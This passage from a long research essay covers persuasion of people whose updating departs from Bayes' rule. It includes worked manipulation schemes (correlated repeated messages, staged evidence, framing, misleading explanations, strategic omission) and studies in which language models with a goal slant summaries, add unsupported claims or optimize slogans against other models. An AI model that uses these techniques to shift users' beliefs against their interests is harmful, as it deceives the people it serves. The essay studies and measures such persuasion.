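Identical copies are enough for the prosecutor because he wants the same belief whether or not the defendant is guilty. As K grows, his conviction rate approaches 100%. The paper's main theorem also covers senders who want different beliefs in different states of the world. The sender can choose any target belief for each state, including one that is badly wrong in that state. With enough messages, he can bring the receiver as close as he likes to the target in every state, with a probability that approaches 1.

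Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a sender who only wants to mislead. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. He wants the receiver to think the probability of state 1 is at least 2/3 when the state is 0, and at most 1/3 when the state is 1. He succeeds a third of the time with one message and 41% of the time with two identical copies. With any number of identical copies, he succeeds at most 50% of the time, because a receiver who knows a message's reliability will read it as pointing to state 1 only if it occurs more often in state 1 than in state 0.

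To do better, he has to send conflicting messages. Suppose he sends ten messages, each correct 60% of the time. When the state is 1, he makes all ten say "1" a third of the time, and exactly four say "1" the rest of the time. Each message is then correct with probability 1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 40% = 60%, just as the receiver believes. But she expects four out of ten in state 0, so when she sees four, her belief in state 1 falls to about 31%. If he does the reverse in state 0, he misleads her two times out of three. A receiver who understood how the messages were related would learn the true state every time, because the number of messages saying "1" is always ten or four in state 1 and zero or six in state 0.

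The theorem requires a sender who can commit to a joint scheme for all the messages and send as many as he likes. The receiver must know how reliable each message is and treat all of them as independent. Levy and colleagues also assume that payoffs change smoothly with the receiver's action and that her best action jumps at only a few beliefs, which the sender can approach from whichever side suits him. They use these assumptions to show that control over beliefs gives the sender the best possible payoff. A chatbot can easily produce the messages, but its users don't know how reliable each one is. The theorem is therefore better read as a limit on what correlation neglect could allow than as a forecast.

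The same error matters when several campaigns address the same voters. *Polarized extremes and the confused centre* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2021) finds that campaigners can manipulate voters who understand each campaign correctly on its own. The campaigners do best by spreading good news out, so that one campaign tends to carry it when another doesn't, and sometimes by bunching all the bad news together.

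### Releasing evidence in stages

A sender gains nothing from timing when the receiver is Bayesian. Each message multiplies her odds by its likelihood ratio, and the product is the same in any order. Even if the sender plans a series of messages, each depending on the results so far, a single investigation could produce the same final beliefs with the same probabilities.

Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that this does not hold for a conservative receiver. They assume that her belief after each message becomes her prior for the next. The judge with a lambda of 0.2 put the probability of guilt at no more than 44%, even after conclusive proof, and acquitted everyone. A second proof would not change a Bayesian's belief, but it raises this judge's from 44% to 55%, and she convicts. If the prosecutor did no more than prove each case twice, the judge would get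 every verdict right.

The prosecutor can also exploit a conservative judge who never completely accepts that a defendant is innocent. In one of Azrieli and Das's examples, the prior probability of guilt is 0.25 and lambda is 0.5. The prosecutor's best single investigation gets a third of defendants convicted and clears the rest. He knows that the cleared defendants are innocent, but the judge still gives each of them a 12.5% chance of being guilty. He can therefore keep running tests that are almost always accurate until enough false positives lead the judge to convict.

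One extra test of this kind gains the prosecutor little. It converts about 2% of the cleared cases into convictions, which raises the overall conviction rate from 33% to 35%. Longer sequences do better, but Azrieli and Das don't find the best one and describe the problem as difficult even in simple settings. They show that the rate cannot exceed 62.5%. When the defendant is innocent, the judge's average belief in guilt cannot rise above the prior of 0.25, so the belief can reach 0.5 in at most half of those cases. Even if every guilty defendant is convicted, the rate is therefore at most 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. A Bayesian judge with the same prior would convict 50%, so this limit leaves open whether a prosecutor using longer sequences could do better with a conservative judge than with a Bayesian one.

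Staging also helps a campaign that only wants voters to think a little better of its candidate. Such a campaign would gain nothing from a Bayesian audience. Suppose the candidate is equally likely to be good or bad, and voters have a lambda of 0.5. The campaign reveals the truth. If the truth is bad, it stops, and voters still give the candidate a 25% chance of being good. If the truth is good, it repeats the proof once, and they reach 87.5%. Averaged over the two cases, their belief rises from 50% to about 56%, although the campaign has said nothing false. Repeating good news indefinitely would bring the average close to 62.5%, and no strategy can get it above 75%.

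These gains depend on how people carry their beliefs from one message to the next. If the receiver adds up all the evidence correctly and discounts it once at the end, sending it in stages has no effect. If each new message pulls her back toward her original opinion, repetition is much less effective. Azrieli and Das mention an experiment by Sarnoff (2025) in which many participants' latest belief was not enough to predict how they would update next, which counts against their main assumption.

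### When staging helps, hurts or makes no difference

An updating rule is divisible if the receiver reaches the same belief whether she processes two messages together or one after the other. Kobayashi shows that a sender does equally well with one round or two in every persuasion problem if and only if the receiver's rule is divisible. This result covers well-behaved rules under which conclusive evidence leads to the same belief whatever the prior was.

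Grether's rule is divisible only when alpha is 1. Overinference and underinference alone therefore give a sender no reason to split up his evidence. Base-rate neglect does, because the judge underweights her prior each time she updates, and by the second round her prior includes everything she learned in the first. For an alpha of 1 or less, the prosecutor's best rate with two rounds is

0.3 + 0.7 × (3/7)^(alpha²/beta)

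With an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 1, the prosecutor can get 87% of defendants convicted in two rounds, compared with 76% in one. His best plan is to send a message that contains no information, which moves the judge's belief in guilt from 30% to 40%, and then run the investigation. More empty messages would bring her closer to 50%, until he could get nearly everyone convicted. Kobayashi considers this outcome unnatural and suggests that economists limit the number of rounds or use a different rule. A real judge seems unlikely to become undecided about a case because she repeatedly receives messages that contain no information.

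The same drift hurts a sender who relies on the prior. The defense lawyer who wanted cases dismissed could persuade this judge 81% of the time in one round. If she has to update twice, his best rate falls to 79%, because the second update further weakens her prior belief that most defendants are innocent. When alpha is above 1, the number of rounds makes no difference to the prosecutor. He can bring the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 0% or 50% in the first round, and an empty second message leaves either belief unchanged.

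The order of the evidence matters too. Suppose a receiver starts at 50% and hears two equally strong messages on opposite sides, each three times as likely in one state as in the other. A Bayesian ends at 50%. A receiver who neglects base rates (alpha 0.5) ends at 37% if the favorable message comes first and 63% if it comes last. A conservative receiver (lambda 0.5) ends at 49% and 51%, respectively. So sending the favorable message last helps the sender much more when the receiver neglects base rates than when she is conservative. Azrieli and Das cite an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues (2011) in which people's final beliefs often depended on the order of the signals.

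Language models seem to be less sensitive to order, at least when they play the receiver. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) split trial records from London's Old Bailey into separate pieces of evidence and had models act as the court. Each model saw the same evidence over three rounds, with the points most favorable to either the prosecution or the defense first. Without instructions on how to update their beliefs, the models were partly insensitive to order, and the larger models' beliefs came closer to what Bayes' rule predicts.

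### Wording that shifts the prior

Repetition and timing still work through evidence. Dütting and colleagues add wording to the theory with a two-step model. The sender first chooses a frame, such as a slogan, before he knows the state, so the frame carries no information about it. The frame changes the receiver's prior, through any psychological mechanism. She then gets a message from a signaling scheme and updates the new prior by Bayes' rule. In their example, a clothing brand uses one slogan for a whole product line and then offers discounts that depend on each product's quality.

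Suppose the prosecutor's opening speech moves the judge's prior from 0.3 to 0.4, while the true share of guilty defendants stays at 30%. She now convicts on a "guilty" result as long as the investigation returns one for no more than 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, of innocent defendants. At that limit, the conviction rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3, or about 77%. Near the original prior, each point the speech adds to the prior raises the conviction rate by about 1.5 points, and a speech that moved the prior to 0.5 would let the prosecutor get everyone convicted. Base-rate neglect with an alpha of 0.5 has the same effect as a speech that moves the prior to just under 0.4.

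The value of a frame is much harder to predict when the sender cannot change his signaling scheme. Suppose an investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. If the judge's prior is 0.33, a "guilty" result leaves her just below 50% and she convicts nobody. If a frame moves her prior to 1/3, the same result brings her to exactly 50% and she convicts about two-thirds of all defendants. Dütting and colleagues prove that when payoffs are drawn at random and some message can arise in every state, such jumps occur with probability 1. A sender who slightly misjudges a frame's effect can therefore gain nothing from it.

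Finding the best frame for a fixed scheme is also NP-hard, which means that no efficient method can solve every such problem unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This holds even if the sender can induce any prior he likes and knows exactly what each frame does. The problem is hard because one prior has to work for every message the receiver might get, and a prior that leads to the right action after one message may lead to the wrong one after another. But the result concerns problems that grow very large, and a firm with a few hundred candidate slogans can simply evaluate each of them.

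If the sender can choose the frame and the scheme together, his best payoff changes smoothly with the prior. A small error about the frame then reduces his payoff only slightly, as long as he designs the scheme with a small margin. The best combination is also easier to find. When he cares only about the receiver's action and can induce any prior, he can choose a frame that leads her to take the action he wants and send no evidence. When frames can induce only some priors, Dütting and colleagues give an approximate method that is slower but still far faster than exhaustive search. They leave open whether the exact problem is hard.

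They then used language models to search for frames that would sell outdoor clothing from a fictional brand, Himalaya, to fashion-conscious buyers. One model wrote a slogan and a product description, a second estimated what buyers would believe after reading them, and a third scored the text for accuracy. A program worked out the best discount scheme for those beliefs, and the first model received the resulting score and revised its text. Claude Sonnet 4 made larger changes between rounds than GPT-5.2 and ended with a better score.

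Language models stood in for the buyers in this search, so the rising scores show that one model got better at changing another model's estimates. The only comparison with people used 55 participants and one text, the real Patagonia description that the search started from. Participants judged which types of product the target customer would expect from the brand. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to theirs, and Claude's put the product types in the same order. Nobody tested whether the improved slogans changed what people believed. Dütting and colleagues cite evidence that wording can shift people's beliefs, such as experiments in which people played the same game differently depending on whether it was called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game".

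### Explaining the evidence to the receiver

A sender can also change how the receiver interprets the evidence without changing the evidence itself. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study senders who offer explanations of facts that everyone already knows. An explanation specifies how probable those facts are in each state of the world. The receiver adopts whichever explanation she has heard that makes the facts most likely given her prior, then updates by Bayes' rule as if it were true.

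Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor correctly assumes that all the startups had the same chance of success. Before seeing the record, she considers every value of that chance equally likely, so after seeing it she gives the next startup a 57% chance. The entrepreneur tells her that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count, which would raise the chance to 80%. His explanation is false, but the record is five times as likely under it as under her assumption (8.3% compared with 1.7%), so she accepts it.

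The investor's mistake is to ignore that the entrepreneur chose the turning point after he saw the results, and to give no weight to how plausible such a change was beforehand. If she had given his story a 10% chance in advance and averaged the two forecasts, her forecast would have been 65%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold in a weaker form of the model, in which receivers average over explanations or apply a stricter test to biased senders.

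This kind of persuasion works less well when the receiver's own explanation already makes the facts unsurprising. The judge accepts a rival explanation only if it makes the evidence at least as probable as her own does. By Bayes' rule, her belief in guilt therefore cannot exceed her prior divided by the overall probability that her own explanation gives to the evidence. If her prior is 0.3 and that probability is 0.75, the prosecutor can raise her belief to at most 0.3/0.75, or 40%. If the probability is only 0.2, the prosecutor could make her certain. Senders therefore do best when the facts look random or contradict what the receiver expected. More data can also help them, since a longer record has more places where they can claim that something changed.

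Competition between senders doesn't reliably bring out the truth. Each sender has an incentive to offer an explanation that fits the past too well, because a rival could otherwise win the receiver over with a better fit. The receiver ends up with an explanation that makes past events unsurprising, so she stays close to her prior. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that this may be why people generally seem stubborn but can change their beliefs a lot after talking to a single persuader. A user alone with a chatbot is hearing from a single persuader.

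*Causal Persuasion* (2026) applies a similar idea to claims about cause and effect. A sender wants the receiver to believe that two causally connected things merely share hidden causes. He cannot persuade a sophisticated receiver of this, but he may persuade a naive one by pointing out a real flaw in her picture of what causes what and offering a different picture that fits the data. The flaw can be in a part of her picture unrelated to the disputed claim.

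In *Strategic Interpretations* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, 2019), the sender's messages have several parts, and he chooses which parts to explain. The receiver cannot tell what a part means until someone shows her how it has related to the truth in the past. The sender's explanations are always accurate. In one example, a general manager tells an employee that he has a future in the company. The head of human resources then explains that this phrase has meant a 50% chance of promotion, but says nothing about the manager's feeble handshake.

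Suppose the prosecutor's report has three parts, each marked 1 or 0. For a guilty defendant, he marks all three parts 1 and explains one of them, chosen at random. For an innocent defendant, he marks only one randomly chosen part 1 and explains that part. The part the judge can read is therefore always marked 1. He truthfully tells her that this part is marked 1 for every guilty defendant and a third of innocent ones. Her belief in guilt rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7/3), or 56%, so she convicts all 100 defendants.

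With two parts, the same method works for any prior of at least 1/3, and Eliaz and colleagues show that the required prior falls quickly as the number of parts grows. The prosecutor doesn't need to commit to the scheme either, because he wins every case and has no reason to depart from it. Asking why he explained one part rather than another would not help the judge, since he picks each part equally often for guilty and innocent defendants. The pair of zeros in the parts the judge cannot read is what reveals that a defendant is innocent.

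## How can an experiment tell exploited bias from useful information?

If a chatbot raises people's agreement with a policy by 5 points, it may have exploited an error in how they update their beliefs, or it may have told them something true and relevant that they didn't know. An experiment can tell these apart if it controls which side the chatbot argues for.

### A test based on average movement

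Suppose an experimenter collects many claims, some true and some false, and flips a coin for each one to decide whether the sender argues that it is true or that it is false. The receiver knows about the coin and knows which side it chose. The coin reveals nothing about the claim, so learning the side should leave her belief at her prior. By Bayes plausibility, her posteriors after this sender's messages must average to the same number:

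average posterior when the sender argues "true" = P(true | the coin chose "true") = P(true) = prior

The same holds when the sender argues "false". So over many claims, a Bayesian's belief does not move toward the assigned side on average, though a single message may change it a lot.

Suppose she starts at 50% on every claim. A sender on the right side finds a strong argument 80% of the time, and a sender on the wrong side finds one 40% of the time. The coin puts the sender on the right side half the time, so she hears a strong argument 60% of the time. A strong argument raises her belief in the sender's side to 67%, and a weak one lowers it to 25%. Her average belief afterward is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5.

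A weak argument for a claim can lower a listener's belief in it. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) explain that this can happen when listeners allow for a speaker's agenda, because a speaker who wants to persuade them would have used a better argument if he had one.

The table shows how other receivers would respond to the same sender.

| Receiver | Belief after a strong argument | Belief after a weak argument | Average shift toward the sender's side |
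|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 67% | 25% | 0 pp |
| Conservative (lambda 0.5) | 58% | 38% | 0 pp |
| Underinference (beta 0.5) | 59% | 37% | −0.2 pp |
| Overinference (beta 2) | 80% | 10% | +2 pp |
| Learns nothing from a weak argument | 67% | 50% | +10 pp |
| Correlation neglect, when the sender makes each strong argument three times | 89% | 25% | +13 pp |
| Thinks the sender argues for the true side 80% of the time | 89% | 57% | +26 pp |

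A clear positive shift is evidence of an error, but a shift of zero does not show that the receiver is Bayesian. A conservative receiver also produces a shift of exactly zero, because her beliefs mix the prior with posteriors that average to the prior. Base-rate neglect produces a shift close to zero. With a prior of 30% and an alpha of 0.5, the receiver's belief that a claim is true rises by about 8 points whichever side the sender takes, so the movements toward and away from the sender's side nearly cancel.

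Yet base-rate neglect raised the prosecutor's conviction rate from 60% to 76%. To detect it, an experiment also has to measure how often receivers choose what the sender wants and compare that rate with the Bayesian benchmark. This works only if receivers initially lean against the sender. With a prior of 50% and a threshold of 50%, the benchmark is 100%, so no result could exceed it.

### How a Bayesian can fail the test

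The last receiver in the table does her arithmetic correctly but is wrong about the sender's motive. She thinks the chatbot usually argues for whatever is true, when a coin flip decided which side it argued. Most people who talk to a chatbot in an experiment could easily assume the same if nobody tells them otherwise. The sender gains from her error, but the error is about the source, so it calls for a different remedy than a mistake in weighing evidence.

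On a single issue, people can also shift toward the side they are assigned to hear without making any error, even if the experimenter assigns both sides. Suppose a policy works and a published trial shows it. A supporter can cite the trial, while an opponent has only arguments that would sound the same whether or not the policy worked. Bayesians who hear the supporter move toward his view, and those who hear the opponent don't move, so on average people move toward the side they hear. If the policy had failed, the supporter would have had no trial to cite, and Bayesians who heard him would have moved away from his view. These movements cancel only when averaged over both issues where the policy works and issues where it fails. The ten policy questions in the British experiment that compared human and AI persuaders are a small sample for this purpose.

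The third difficulty is that most experiments measure attitudes. A rating of 60 out of 100 for "the government should build more prisons" is not a 60% probability, and no fact would show it to be right or wrong. A message may raise the rating by making someone care more about public safety. This change does not violate Bayes' rule, which covers beliefs about facts and does not determine what a person should value. Some participants may also raise their rating to be polite to a partner who has just argued hard for one side.

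### What a better experiment needs

An experimenter can separate useful information from the rest of the shift by using claims with known answers and comparing receivers whose sender was on the right side with those whose sender was on the wrong side. In the example, the Bayesian's belief in the sender's side rises by 8 points when the sender is right and falls by 8 when the sender is wrong, so all of the movement is toward the truth. The receiver who trusts the chatbot too much moves toward its side by 33 points when it is right and by 20 when it is wrong. Half the difference, about 6 points, reflects information. The average, about 26 points, is movement she would not have made if she had understood the sender. Some chatbot experiments use quiz questions, which have known answers.

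Known answers also reveal whether participants' priors are accurate. Bayes plausibility keeps the average belief constant only if the claims are true as often as the receiver expects. Agranov and Detkova (2025), in *How We Think Others Update Beliefs*, find that people grasp the basic principle that when two people share a prior, neither expects new evidence to shift the other's beliefs in a particular direction. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that when two people's priors differ, each expects information to reduce their disagreement, and more informative evidence to reduce it further.

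An experimenter who knows that half the claims are true should therefore expect Bayesian participants who start at 30% to become more confident in them. With the sender from the example, their average belief rises by 2.7 points when he argues "true" and by 3.1 points when he argues "false". The second rise is movement away from the side he argues, so when sides are assigned at random, the average movement toward his side is close to zero. If he had always argued "true", the 2.7-point rise would have looked like successful manipulation.

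Receivers should report probabilities, and the experimenter should pay them under a rule that rewards honest reports. Receivers also need to know the sender's policy. The experimenter can't write out a language model's full signaling scheme, but can disclose the coin and the model's instructions. Receivers can also see a sample of earlier conversations with the correct answers, so that they learn how well the model argues when it is wrong.

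The rules about lying also matter. *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, by Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, studies cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion in one framework. It predicts that commitment makes a sender's messages more informative if he can lie freely. If he can only show or hide real evidence, the paper predicts that commitment lets him reveal less, because without commitment receivers assume the worst about whatever he hides, which pushes him to reveal everything.

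### Noisy choices in an urn game

Laboratory games meet several of these requirements, though usually without conversation. *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design* (Tang and Ho, 2021) tested how well the Bayesian model predicts the choices of 400 online workers. Each worker answered 20 questions about two urns, X and Y, knowing how likely each urn was to be chosen and how many red and blue balls each contained. The worker saw one ball drawn from the chosen urn and guessed which urn it was, earning 3 cents for a correct guess. The researchers played a sender who wants the worker to guess X whichever urn was chosen. This is the prosecutor's problem with urns instead of defendants, and the contents of the two urns are the signaling scheme.

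The prior probability of urn X was 40% for 199 workers and 20% for the other 201. Both groups saw eight schemes, designed so that a Bayesian who saw a red ball would give urn X a posterior probability of 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%. The share of workers who guessed X rose gradually with the correct posterior, whereas a Bayesian would switch from guessing Y to guessing X at 50%. The two groups also behaved differently when the correct posterior was the same, which Bayesians would not do.

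Tang and Ho compared the Bayesian prediction with a discrete-choice model, which treats a decision as partly random:

P(guess X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(2b − 1)))

Here b is the worker's belief in urn X, which can lie between the correct posterior and some fixed reference belief. The parameter k measures how sharply her choices respond to that belief. As k grows, the curve approaches the Bayesian's sudden switch at 50%. Both models included a share of workers who guess at random. On data not used for fitting, the discrete-choice model's squared error in the 40% group was 0.042, and the Bayesian model's was 0.123. In the 20% group the errors were 0.051 and 0.123.

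The randomness hurts the sender. With a prior of 40%, the Bayesian benchmark is 80%, because a red ball appears 80% of the time and everyone who sees one guesses X. But a red ball raises a Bayesian's belief in X to exactly 50%, and at that belief someone who chooses according to the formula guesses X only half the time, however large k is. The sender would get a guess of X about 40% of the time.

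The scheme that earned the most from real workers in this group led to a correct posterior between 60% and 70%. A red ball then appears at most 67% of the time, so the sender's payoff from red balls fell at least 13 points short of the benchmark. Tang and Ho's measure leaves out workers who guessed X after a blue ball, so the full shortfall is probably a little smaller.

This game had no written messages from the sender and used only one simple kind of evidence, in which at least one urn always contained only red balls. Because the workers reported only their guesses, the fit of the discrete-choice model cannot show how much of the departure came from wrong beliefs and how much from careless choices.

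### Errors about evidence and errors about motives

An experiment can separate different errors by asking participants for their beliefs at several stages. *The Errors behind Being Persuaded* (Guan) distinguishes probabilistic errors (mistakes in applying Bayes' rule) from strategic errors (mistakes about what the persuader's choice of evidence reveals). *Online Appendix for Disentangling Probabilistic and Strategic Errors* (Geng and Guan) describes the games and gives detailed estimates.

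In one version, a box is red with probability 40%. The persuader, another participant, sees its color and chooses either a perfect test or one that is right 75% of the time. The receiver sees which test he chose and the result, then accepts or rejects. Accepting earns her 15 if the box is red and 6 if it isn't, while rejecting earns her 10, so she should accept only if the probability of red is at least 4/9, or about 44%. The persuader earns 10 if she rejects, 12 if she accepts and the box is red, and 21 if she accepts and it isn't. He therefore always wants her to accept, especially when the box isn't red and she would earn more by rejecting.

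A persuader with a red box should choose the perfect test, so choosing the weak one suggests that the box isn't red. This held in the experiment, where persuaders chose the weak test 691 times and the box was red in only 111 of those cases (16%). A receiver who takes this into account should raise her belief that the box is red to only about 36% after a "red" result from the weak test, and should reject. A receiver who ignores the persuader's choice starts at 40%, reaches 67% after the same result, and accepts.

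Geng and Guan also ran the games without asking for beliefs. In one of the four settings, receivers accepted 63% of the time after a weak test with a "red" result. The other three settings used less accurate tests, had the persuader secretly set the probability of red, or did both. Across all four, acceptance after this result ranged from 52% to 70%, although the theory predicts that a receiver who understands the persuader would never accept. These rates did not differ significantly from those in the main experiment.

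In the main experiment, receivers stated their beliefs before and after they saw the choice of test, and again after they saw the result. Geng and Guan estimated each receiver's errors from 20 rounds of these reports. The median alpha was about 0.3 and the median beta was 0.77, so the typical receiver gave far too little weight to what she had believed before the result and somewhat too little to the result itself. The median strategic naivety was 0.87, on a scale where 0 means a receiver infers everything she should from the choice of test and 1 means she infers nothing.

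With a judge who had these values of alpha and beta, the prosecutor could raise his conviction rate from 60% to about 80%. The ball-drawing experiments described earlier, which could not detect base-rate neglect, implied a small loss for him. The new estimate may overstate the neglect in a courtroom. A receiver in this game used her own guess about the persuader as the base rate and had reason to distrust that guess, whereas the judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The estimated alpha also varied a lot by setting, from 0.17 to 0.47.

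Guan uses a loose definition of comparable size, counting the two kinds of error as comparable if neither changes the receiver's final belief more than ten times as much as the other does. By this standard, the errors were comparable for at least 74% of receivers in every setting. The strategic error had the larger effect for 64% to 86% of receivers, depending on the setting and the equilibrium used as the benchmark.

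The two errors were also largely unrelated. Receivers who had taken a course in probability or statistics stayed closer to Bayes' rule, but they were no less naive about persuaders. Receivers who scored higher on a reasoning test were less naive. Practice helped little. Average naivety ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across settings in the first ten rounds, and from 0.57 to 0.80 in the last ten.

Given these results, an experiment with chatbots should mainly control how receivers view the sender. People who read each argument correctly could still move toward the assigned side because they don't ask why the sender chose it. Telling them that a coin flip picked the side may not be enough, since many of Geng and Guan's receivers failed to account for a simpler motive even after 20 rounds.

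### Language models in formal persuasion games

Three recent papers studied language models in formal persuasion games and also involved people, but none measured a model sender's payoff when the receivers were human. They therefore cannot show whether models exceed the Bayesian benchmark when persuading people.

Cheng and You recruited 45 people to review 149 conversations in which one model, DeepSeek-R1, tried to persuade another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each conversation had three rounds, and the reviewers judged the second model's decision after each one. They found its changes of position generally reasonable in both direction and size. This supports using a model as a stand-in for a receiver, but the reviewers did not report whether the arguments changed their own minds. A reaction can also look reasonable to an observer without matching how people would react in its place.

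In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models describe their own honesty as part of the pitch. In one example, a seller tells the buyer to assume an 80% chance that he is lying if the car is bad. A buyer who believes this thinks the seller is 1.25 times as likely to say "the car is good" when it is good as when it is bad, which would raise a belief of 50% to 56%. In these scenarios the receiver starts out only just unwilling to accept, so a small change in belief can be enough. But nothing holds the seller to his stated rate of lying, so his description of the signaling scheme is cheap talk rather than commitment.

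When the models had the numbers for each scenario, pitches of this kind persuaded model receivers 82% of the time with calculations and 77% of the time in ordinary language alone. Other pitches succeeded about 60% of the time. In the human part of the study, 25 volunteers with backgrounds in AI research compared pairs of messages on persuasiveness, emotional resonance, credibility, logic and fluency. They favored the two Bayesian styles in 398 of their 625 choices, or 64%.

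This figure overstates their advantage. One of the five pairings set the two Bayesian styles against each other, so a Bayesian message always won that pairing. If each pairing received an equal number of choices, Bayesian messages won 273 of the remaining 500, or 55%. The volunteers were also judging the messages rather than making the decisions the messages were about. Several said they had not checked the calculations carefully, but that including them made the argument "look very reasonable".

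In Cheng and colleagues' study of Old Bailey trials, crowdworkers checked a model's labels for how strong each piece of evidence was and whether pieces overlapped. The human decisions came from the courts, and the researchers fitted Grether's rule to verdicts from 446 court sessions covering 56,623 cases. Stronger models' verdicts matched the real ones more often when the models were given the fitted exponents than when they were asked to play a persona, by roughly 4.7% to 9.1%.

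However, the courts heard human witnesses and prosecutors, and nobody knows which defendants were guilty. The fitted exponents may therefore reflect errors in the evidence labels or a court's standard of proof as well as its biases. The same paper trained small models to persuade receivers that had various biases. These models changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesian receivers, but the receivers were again language models.

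An experiment with Tang and Ho's urns could measure exploited bias directly. The experimenter would tell a language model which urn the ball came from and instruct it to get a worker to guess urn X, using any messages it liked. The worker would know that X has a prior of 40%. If the worker also knew the model's instructions, a Bayesian would ignore the messages and always guess Y. A control group without messages would show how often people guess X anyway. Any increase over that group would measure how much the model gains from people believing a sender they have no reason to believe. If people guessed X more than 80% of the time, the model would beat the Bayesian benchmark.

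## Can a model mislead people with true statements alone?

A sender who says nothing false still decides which facts to mention, how much space to give each one, and how to word them. Omission means leaving out a relevant fact, as when a landlord's chatbot praises a flat's new kitchen to a possible tenant but never mentions the damp bedroom. Selective emphasis means including every fact but giving some of them more space or a better position, as when the chatbot spends four sentences on the kitchen and ends with "some damp". Framing means choosing between wordings that carry the same information, as when the chatbot says the boiler worked on 95% of winter days instead of saying it failed on 5% of them.

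A Bayesian tenant who knew how the chatbot chooses its material would not be swayed by emphasis or framing. If the chatbot puts good news first and picks flattering wording for every flat, the order and wording give her no information about this one, so she ignores them and relies on the facts, all of which she has. A real tenant may still react to the wording, and Dütting and colleagues model that reaction as a shift in her prior.

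Even a Bayesian can correct for omissions only on average. Suppose 40% of a landlord's flats are damp and he surveys a random half of them. His chatbot reports a survey if it found no damp, and otherwise doesn't mention damp. Out of 100 flats, it reports no damp in 30 and says nothing about the other 70, of which 40 are damp. A tenant who knows this rule and hears nothing about damp puts the chance of it at 40/70, or 57%. Her estimates are right on average, but she can't tell which of the 70 flats are damp.

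A tenant who infers nothing from the chatbot's silence keeps her estimate at 40%. Across all 100 flats, her average estimate is 0.7 × 40%, or 28%, so the chatbot has lowered it by 12 points without making a false statement. This mistake seems to be common. The typical receiver in Geng and Guan's experiment ignored most of what they could have learned from a persuader's choice of test.

Persuasion harms a receiver if she ends up making a worse decision, by her own standards, than she would have made with all the facts. Most experiments measure only changes of mind, which are not necessarily harmful.

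### Which techniques models choose

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model versions on 160 scenarios, each with six facts about a decision, three favorable and three adverse. Each model summarized the facts twice, once under a neutral instruction and once in a role with a goal, such as an enrollment specialist whose program aims to get more families to join a health plan. The models were not told how to pursue the goal.

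The models included 99.6% of the adverse facts under the neutral instruction and 98.5% when they had a goal. Having a goal affected order and wording more. Favorable facts came before adverse ones about 11 percentage points more often, and all 12 models described the facts in more favorable language. The changes were largest in scenarios about media, workplaces and finance, and close to zero for most models in legal scenarios.

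In the health plan scenario, the neutral summary listed $8,900 as the most a family could pay in a year and ended with a warning about unpredictable costs. In the enrollment specialist's version, the figure became "just $8,900" and the plan's limited out-of-network coverage became an "emergency safety net". The model also added a claim that was not among the six facts, that this restriction keeps premiums low. Only the instruction for the neutral summary prohibited additions.

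Two annotators then compared 50 pairs of summaries, the 25 with the most measured distortion and the 25 with the least. They could see the six facts but didn't know which summary was written with the goal. For the most distorted pairs, 56% of their judgments named that summary as the one giving the more unduly favorable impression, compared with 14% for the least distorted pairs. However, the annotators only judged the text and made no decisions based on it.

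The models therefore relied mostly on emphasis and framing, which would have no effect on a Bayesian who knew their goal. But six short facts fit easily into one summary, so there is little reason to drop any, whereas a model writing a news article from dozens of reports has to leave most of the material out.

### Selected facts compared with fabrications

Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, tested whether lies persuade readers more than selected facts do. They had language models write positive or negative news articles about a subject. Some articles used only selected facts from mainstream media accounts, some exaggerated, and some contained fabrications. In a randomized experiment, the lies had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than that of the selected facts.

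*Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers* (Gardiner, Tohidi and Haider, 2024) describes an earlier pilot that produced slanted articles from coverage of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate rise in March 2023. GPT-4 labeled every sentence in the coverage as a fact, an opinion or a quote, and as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers removed duplicates and gave GPT either 16 positive facts or 16 negative ones. To vary the framing, they added four positive or four negative quotes and opinions and told the model to write in a matching tone. Reading one slanted article changed how people saw the event, and negative slants had more effect than positive ones.

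Whether lies persuade better than selected facts depends on how many facts support the sender's side. Sixteen true statements on one side make a strong case, so a fabrication may add little. A sender with only one or two useful facts would probably gain more from lying. The result of Allen and colleagues is therefore best read as showing that lies are unnecessary on well-covered news topics, where someone has reported almost every angle.

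Readers who assume such an article is a fair sample of what is known make the same mistake as the tenant who infers nothing from silence, even if they weigh every fact in the article correctly.

True statements may have a further advantage outside the laboratory because they can reach more people. Knowledge at Wharton's *Biased News Can Be More Dangerous Than Fake News on Social Media* describes a study of vaccine content on Facebook that Allen also worked on. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines, for example by focusing on statistical anomalies, had a much larger total effect on vaccine hesitancy than stories that professional fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. Gardiner and colleagues put the difference at 46 times. The total reflects the size of the audience as well as how persuasive each story was, and people wrote the stories, not models.

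Readers' sense of bias is a poor guide to whether an article leaves things out. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, showed 180 Americans political news that models had rewritten in neutral or extreme language, with balanced or one-sided content. Readers saw balanced articles as more biased when the language was extreme. If people judge slant partly by tone, a calm article with half the facts missing could seem fair. The study measured trust and perceived bias, but did not test whether readers' beliefs became less accurate.

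### Summaries that change the tone of a review

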